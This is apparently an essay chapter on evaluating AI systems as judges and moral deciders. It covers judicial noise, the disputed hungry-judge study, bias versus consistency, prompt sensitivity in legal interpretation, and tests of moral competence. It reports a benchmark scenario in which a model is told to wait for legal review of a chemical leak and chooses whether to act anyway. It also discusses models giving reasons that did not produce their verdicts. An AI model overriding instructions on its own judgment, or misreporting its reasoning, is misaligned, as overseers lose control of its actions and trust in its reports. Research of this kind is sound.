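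The book also discusses a 1981 study in which 208 federal judges sentenced the defendants in 16 invented cases. The average sentence was seven years, and the standard deviation among judges on the same case was 3.4 years. If the sentences followed a bell curve, two randomly chosen judges would differ by an average of 3.8 years. Some judges were harsher than others overall, and judges also differed in which cases they treated harshly. Each of these two kinds of variation had a standard deviation of about 2.4 years (their squares add, so 2.4² + 2.4² is roughly 3.4²). The study predates the federal Sentencing Guidelines, so the figures may not describe judges today.

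### The hungry judges

The most famous example of human inconsistency is also one of the least well supported. Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso (2011) examined 1,112 rulings by eight Israeli judges, mostly on requests for parole. The share of favorable rulings fell from about 65% at the start of a session to nearly zero at the end, then returned to about 65% after a food break. People often cite this as proof that parole decisions depend on when the judge last ate.

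But the cases weren't in random order. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard replied in 2011 that prisoners without a lawyer usually came last in a session and won 15% of the time, compared with 35% for those with one. A judge who never got hungry would therefore seem to become harsher before each break. The difference between prisoners with and without lawyers can explain a drop of about 20 points at most, and Danziger and colleagues answered that the pattern remained after they accounted for lawyers. Glöckner (2016) added that favorable rulings took about seven minutes and unfavorable ones about five, so a judge who avoids starting a long case just before lunch will mostly have quick refusals at the end of a session. Glöckner's simulations suggested that the original study had overestimated the effect of hunger. The order and timing of cases could plausibly account for much of the drop, although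 nobody has shown that hunger had no effect.

An evaluator who accepts the original hungry-judge result uncritically will exaggerate what a machine can offer. The judges granted about 36% of requests overall. If the evaluator assumes that a rested judge would have granted 65% all day, hunger caused 29 wrongful refusals in every 100 requests, and a machine would prevent all of them because it doesn't get hungry. If the order and timing of cases explain two-thirds of that 29-point gap, the machine's advantage shrinks to about 10 in 100. If they explain all of it, the machine has no advantage. Afrouzi, in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster* (2024), suggests revisiting any effort to automate judging that the hungry-judge effect inspired, because researchers dispute whether the effect is real.

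### When consistent is worse

Even where human noise is real and large, a perfectly consistent system can be further from the right answer. Kahneman and colleagues use a standard statistical result that they call the error equation:

average squared error = bias² + noise².

In sentencing, bias is the difference between the average sentence length and the right one, and noise is the standard deviation of the lengths around that average. Suppose a system always gives sentences that are six months too long, while human judges give sentences that are two months too long on average, with noise of five months.

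| Decider | Bias (months) | Noise (months) | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | 6 | 0 | 36 |
| One judge | 2 | 5 | 29 |
| Average of three judges | 2 | 2.9 | 12.3 |

A single judge has a smaller average squared error than the system despite being much less consistent. Averaging three judges' sentences divides the squared noise by three without changing the bias, so the error falls to 4 + 25/3, or about 12. As with the votes in Condorcet's jury theorem, this works only if the judges' deviations are independent. A court worried about noise could therefore improve its sentences much more by adding two judges than by adopting this system. The system would need a bias below about 5.4 months to beat one judge and below 3.5 months to beat the average of three.

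The calculation assumes that a right sentence exists and that someone knows what it is. Kahneman and colleagues compare measuring noise to looking at a target from behind, where you can see how widely the shots are scattered but not how close they came to the bullseye. A consistency test likewise can fill in the table's noise column but not its bias column. Using the average judge's sentence as the right one would set the judges' bias to zero by definition.

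### One error in every courtroom

The equation also treats each case separately, which hides a difference between many judges and one widely used system. If a state used this system to sentence 10,000 people, it would add 5,000 years of unjustified imprisonment in total. The judges' bias of two months would add about 1,700 years. Their noise would also make many individual sentences unjustly long or short, but these errors would nearly cancel out in the total.

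A consistent system can also repeat the same mistake against the same person. Suppose a prisoner who deserves release has a 20% chance of being wrongly refused by any given parole panel. If three panels hear the case in successive years and make independent mistakes, the chance that all three refuse is 0.2³, or 0.8%. Suppose instead that a single system wrongly refuses 20% of deserving prisoners because of a quirk in how it processes their files. The files barely change from year to year, so nearly all of those prisoners will be refused three times. An appeal won't help them if the appeals body uses the same system. Creel and Hellman make a related point about hiring in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022). An arbitrary rule is a nuisance when one company uses it, but it can shut a person out of work if every company does.

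Once someone finds a shared error, a single correction can fix it everywhere, which isn't possible with several hundred judges. This advantage depends on someone looking for such errors, and tests that only measure inconsistency can't reveal a shared bias.

### What happens when the wording changes

A mechanical rule, such as a points table, has no noise, but language models can be very sensitive to wording, which is a kind of noise. GPT-5 did, however, give the same legally correct answer in every run of the accident case.

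Purushothama and colleagues, whose study mentioned earlier found models' legal interpretations unstable, used 138 insurance disputes that each depended on the meaning of a word. One was whether a policy for "landscaping" covers a contractor who installed a trampoline in a family's backyard. The researchers asked 15 models about each dispute in nine ways, for instance by reversing "yes or no", by asking whether the contractor was *not* covered, or by offering lettered options. Only nine of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute produced the same conclusion under all nine wordings. Somebody who wants a particular conclusion could keep rewording the question until the model gives it, which the researchers call "prompt shopping".

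The figure of nine in 2,070 understates the models' consistency, because one differing answer among the nine wordings is enough to fail. GPT-4 answered all nine wordings the same way on only five disputes, but on average it gave its more common answer to 7.4 of them. About 18% of its answers still contradicted its own majority, so at least that share must have been wrong if each dispute has one right answer. Some wordings were also confusing, such as one that asked whether the model disagrees that someone is not covered. Without the four most troublesome wordings, about a third of the combinations were unanimous.

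Consistency could also be a bad sign. Purushothama and colleagues compare six of the models to stopped clocks because, when asked the plain yes-or-no question, each model gave the same answer to at least 127 of the 138 disputes, whatever the facts were.

These results are weak evidence about current systems, since none of the models was designed to reason before answering. They also don't show that people are more consistent, because the human answers came from an earlier survey that hadn't varied the question in these ways. A double negative might well confuse people too.

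### Four measures that need no correct verdict

*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) tested nine newer models on harder choices, in three simulated jobs where either of two actions was defensible. In one job, the model monitors an industrial site and detects a chemical leak. It has been told to wait for legal review, but waiting may let the chemicals spread. In another, it decides whether to recommend a more expensive plan to a confused elderly customer. In the third, it decides whether to answer a customer's question about data policies directly or just provide a link.

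Libert and colleagues wrote each scenario in five wordings that kept the relevant facts the same, and at five levels of seriousness, from a contained leak to one that poisons a nature reserve and a nearby school. They ran every combination 100 times and measured four things.

- *Stability* is how little the verdicts change between wordings.
- *Monotonicity* is whether the verdicts move in one direction as the stakes rise. It is roughly the net change from the lowest level to the highest, divided by the total movement along the way. If a model acts in 90%, 60%, 30%, 10% and then 40% of runs, the net change is 50 points and the total movement is 110, so it scores about 0.45.
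- *Decisiveness* is how far the model is from flipping a coin. If it chooses an action in a share *p* of runs, the score is 1 − 4*p*(1 − *p*), averaged over the levels. This gives 0 when *p* is 50% and 0.64 when *p* is 90%.
- *Pareto viability* is whether the model makes the obvious choice when extra facts remove the conflict, for example because a manager has authorized it to stop the leak.

The fourth measure prevents a model that always gives the same answer from passing. A model that never acts would get a perfect 1 on each of the first three measures, but it would be right in only half of the cases where the conflict has been removed, which gives a score of 0. The overall score multiplies the four measures and takes the fourth root, so a zero on any of them makes the total zero.

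No model did well on all three scenarios, and the models' average scores ranged from 0.53 to 0.75. At one level of seriousness, rewording a scenario produced a 99-percentage-point change in how often Claude Sonnet 4.6 took an action. Eight of the nine models had at least one swing of more than 50 points. Doing well on one scenario also didn't guarantee doing well on another. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.99 on the chemical leak and 0.21 on the data policies, so it would have seemed nearly perfect if tested only on the leak.

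Three scenarios are too few to rank the models, as Libert and colleagues acknowledge, and newer versions of several of them are now in use. The lack of human participants matters more for a superiority claim. If rewording a file moved judges' decisions by 60 points, a model whose decisions moved by 50 would still do better on this measure.

Testing people this way is harder, because a judge who sees the same file twice will remember it. Researchers usually assign different versions to different judges at random instead. This can show that judges as a group respond to something irrelevant, but not how often any one judge would contradict an earlier decision. A fair comparison would measure the system the same way, by the average difference between versions rather than a count of every contradiction.

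### Moral performance and moral competence

Consistency tests can also help distinguish understanding from imitation. *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Haas and colleagues, Nature, 2026) separates *moral performance*, which is producing morally appropriate answers, from *moral competence*, which is producing them because of the morally relevant considerations. A model could perform well by repeating what people have written about similar problems. Haas and colleagues call this the facsimile problem.

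The philosopher Joshua May, a co-author of the paper, described its proposed tests to the UAB Reporter (2026), the news site of the University of Alabama at Birmingham. The first step is to write questions that models can't have seen before and whose expected answer is hard to guess. One of the paper's examples involves artificial insemination that creates very unusual family relationships. Evaluators would then repeat each question in different words and formats, since researchers have found models giving opposite answers to the same question depending on whether it was open-ended or multiple choice.

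They would also add and remove details, some relevant and some not. Lying to a spouse is usually wrong, but most people make an exception for a surprise party, so a competent decider should judge that lie differently. Its judgment shouldn't depend on whether the lie happens on a Monday or a Tuesday.

Haas and colleagues don't think a clever test can solve every problem, because norms vary between cultures and a detail that matters in one place may not matter in another. They suggest an international effort to develop tests for different cultures. May doubts that current systems have moral competence but thinks future ones might.

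### Finding what matters in a messy story

Most tests of moral judgment use scenarios with little irrelevant detail. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 papers that evaluate the moral abilities of language models and found only one that made a model pick out the relevant facts from a raw stream of information. In their view, the others do "99% of the work" for the model and then test it on the rest.

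In *Discerning What Matters* (2026, first posted in 2025), Kilov, Hendy and colleagues tried to measure how much this helps. Their first experiment used 12 moral scenarios from published research. Six models and a group of ordinary people each listed the morally relevant features, weighted them, gave reasons, reached a conclusion and identified what further information would help. Then 590 other people compared pairs of answers without being told that some came from AI models. The second experiment used 12 new scenarios that mixed relevant features with irrelevant details and avoided morally loaded language. It also added answers by professional philosophers.

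Kilov and colleagues use log-odds to report how well models identified what was morally relevant compared with ordinary people. The log-odds convert into the share of comparisons a model would be expected to win against those people.

| Model | Published scenarios | New scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | No clear difference |
| GPT-o1 | 56% | No clear difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
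| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No clear difference | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | No clear difference | No clear difference |

No model did significantly worse than the people on the published scenarios, or significantly better at this task on the new ones. The models did better relative to the people at later steps, and on the new scenarios none differed significantly from them at giving reasons or reaching a clear conclusion. The philosophers didn't outperform the ordinary people at anything, which is another reason to be careful about choosing raters by their credentials.

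Irrelevant detail may not be the whole explanation for the reversal. The models could have seen the published scenarios in training, but not the new ones. Different people also wrote the human answers in each experiment. In both experiments, the researchers picked the best human answer to each scenario but used each model's first response. This favored the people both times, so it doesn't explain the reversal, but it means the percentages don't compare the models with typical people. As in other rating studies, style may also have influenced the results.

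The models date from early 2025 or before. In their more recent reanalysis of another test, Zhu and Lazar concluded that current models can identify moral considerations in structured dilemmas and weigh them reasonably. They added that such a model could still fail in messier settings where it has to work out for itself what matters. This is another reason to test a system on whole parole files instead of summaries.

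### Whether the reasons match the verdict

Of the 69 papers that Snoswell and colleagues surveyed, 52 compared models' verdicts with a reference answer and 28 tested consistency. About half asked models to justify their verdicts, and 27 judged the quality of the reasoning. None investigated whether the stated reasons actually produced the verdicts.

Snoswell and colleagues argue that because reasonable people often disagree about moral questions, we should judge a system by whether it is reasonable, as we judge one another, rather than by whether it matches a reference answer. A reasonable decider reaches verdicts within an acceptable range, supports them with adequate reasons, treats similar cases alike and makes understandable mistakes. The reasons have to be genuine, because other people rely on them to predict what the decider will do. If a board refuses Foy because of the gravity of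 the shooting, other prisoners will expect it to treat equally grave crimes the same way.

Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that a model can mention a consideration without using it in its reasoning, so reading its opinion isn't enough to check its reasons. Even a sincere statement that harm matters doesn't determine the verdict, since a utilitarian would add up the harm to everyone, while a follower of Kant would refuse to use one person merely as a means, whatever the total.

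An evaluator can test a system's stated reasons by changing the facts. Suppose a system refuses parole to 100 prisoners, each time citing a bad disciplinary record as the only reason. The evaluator changes the record in each file to a clean one and resubmits the files. If 40 refusals become releases, the stated reason was necessary in those cases. In the other 60, something the opinion left out was enough for a refusal. Where an opinion gives several reasons, any one of them might have been sufficient, so the evaluator has to remove them all at once.

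The opposite test checks for influences the opinions never mention. If changing only the prisoner's name reverses 10 of the 100 verdicts, something about the names affected the decisions, however good the written reasons are. Human judges can fail this test too, as they did in the war crimes experiment, where the defendant's character affected their decisions but they left it out of their written reasons.

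### Does anything matter besides the output?

Volokh would probably regard much of this as unnecessary. He asks only that an AI judge give reasons that support its decision, not that it explain how it reached the decision. If the opinion is persuasive, he sees little reason to care what produced it.

Afrouzi argues that never making a mistake isn't enough to make a machine's legal judgments valid. In a thought experiment, a "syntax monster" knows every statistical pattern in everything ever written and can predict, word for word, what a human judge would write. The monster replaces the judge and rules that Tom must pay Chris ten shillings. Tom asks why. The written opinion contains a legal argument, but the monster actually based its ruling on which words tend to follow others. That explains the ruling, as physics could, but doesn't attempt to justify it. Afrouzi thinks AI judges are in the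 same position because they all work from correlations.

Volokh could reply that Tom has been given a good argument and doesn't need another. Afrouzi answers that anyone might come up with a justification afterward without changing the basis of the decision. In many legal cases no outcome is right in advance, and part of what makes an outcome right is that a judge reached it by considering reasons. This point is serious for value-laden cases in particular, because when there is no correct verdict to match, the output alone may not show that a decision was good.

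Afrouzi considers the objection that human decisions also come from the activity of neurons rather than from reasons. He replies that this confuses two levels, since a judge's conscious reasoning happens at a higher level than brain activity and can't be reduced to it. Juries are a harder problem because courts accept their verdicts even though they give no reasons. Afrouzi calls this objection powerful and accepts that the argument may have to exclude jury trials.

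The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that a machine can base its verdicts only on correlation. If human reasoning can exist at a higher level than neurons, someone could say the same of a model that works through the considerations before reaching a verdict, especially if changing a consideration changes the verdict. Afrouzi would deny this, because he thinks algorithms can be reduced to what happens in their circuits, while human thought can't be reduced to what happens in the brain. Testing verdicts can't settle this dispute in the philosophy of mind, because the thought experiment already assumes that the machine's output is perfect.

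An evaluator can still say which claims Afrouzi's argument affects. Afrouzi accepts that an economist's market forecast needs no moral or legal rationale, so a machine could take over that job without losing anything important. The same presumably applies to forecasting whether a defendant will miss court. But a person who accepts the argument will deny that a machine can validly decide how long someone should be punished, however good its verdicts look.

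Testing whether a system's stated reasons are genuine is useful even to someone who cares only about its output, because an evaluator can check only a sample of cases. A system that refuses parole because of violent conduct will probably treat the next violent prisoner the same way, but one that responds to a phrase that happened to appear in such prisoners' files may not. Haas and colleagues make this practical argument for testing competence. They think competence is likely to be the best evidence that a system will keep performing well when many people use it.

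### What a failure or a pass supports

A system that contradicts itself more often than the judges it would replace could still be better overall. By the error equation, a noisy decider with little bias can beat a consistent one with a large bias. But showing that the system has less bias requires a standard of correctness, which these cases lack. So if the system does worse than the judges on these tests, the claim that it is better should be dropped unless someone finds other evidence.

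A system that passes may have avoided some kinds of error without judging well. In the scenario about data policies, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the customer's question directly almost every time, while Kimi K2.6 followed its instructions to hold back in 85% to 90% of runs. They had the two highest scores of the nine models, 0.81 and 0.80. Libert and colleagues deliberately designed the measures to reward a coherent policy without choosing which policy was right. The scores are therefore almost no help to a company deciding which of the two opposite answers to give its customers.
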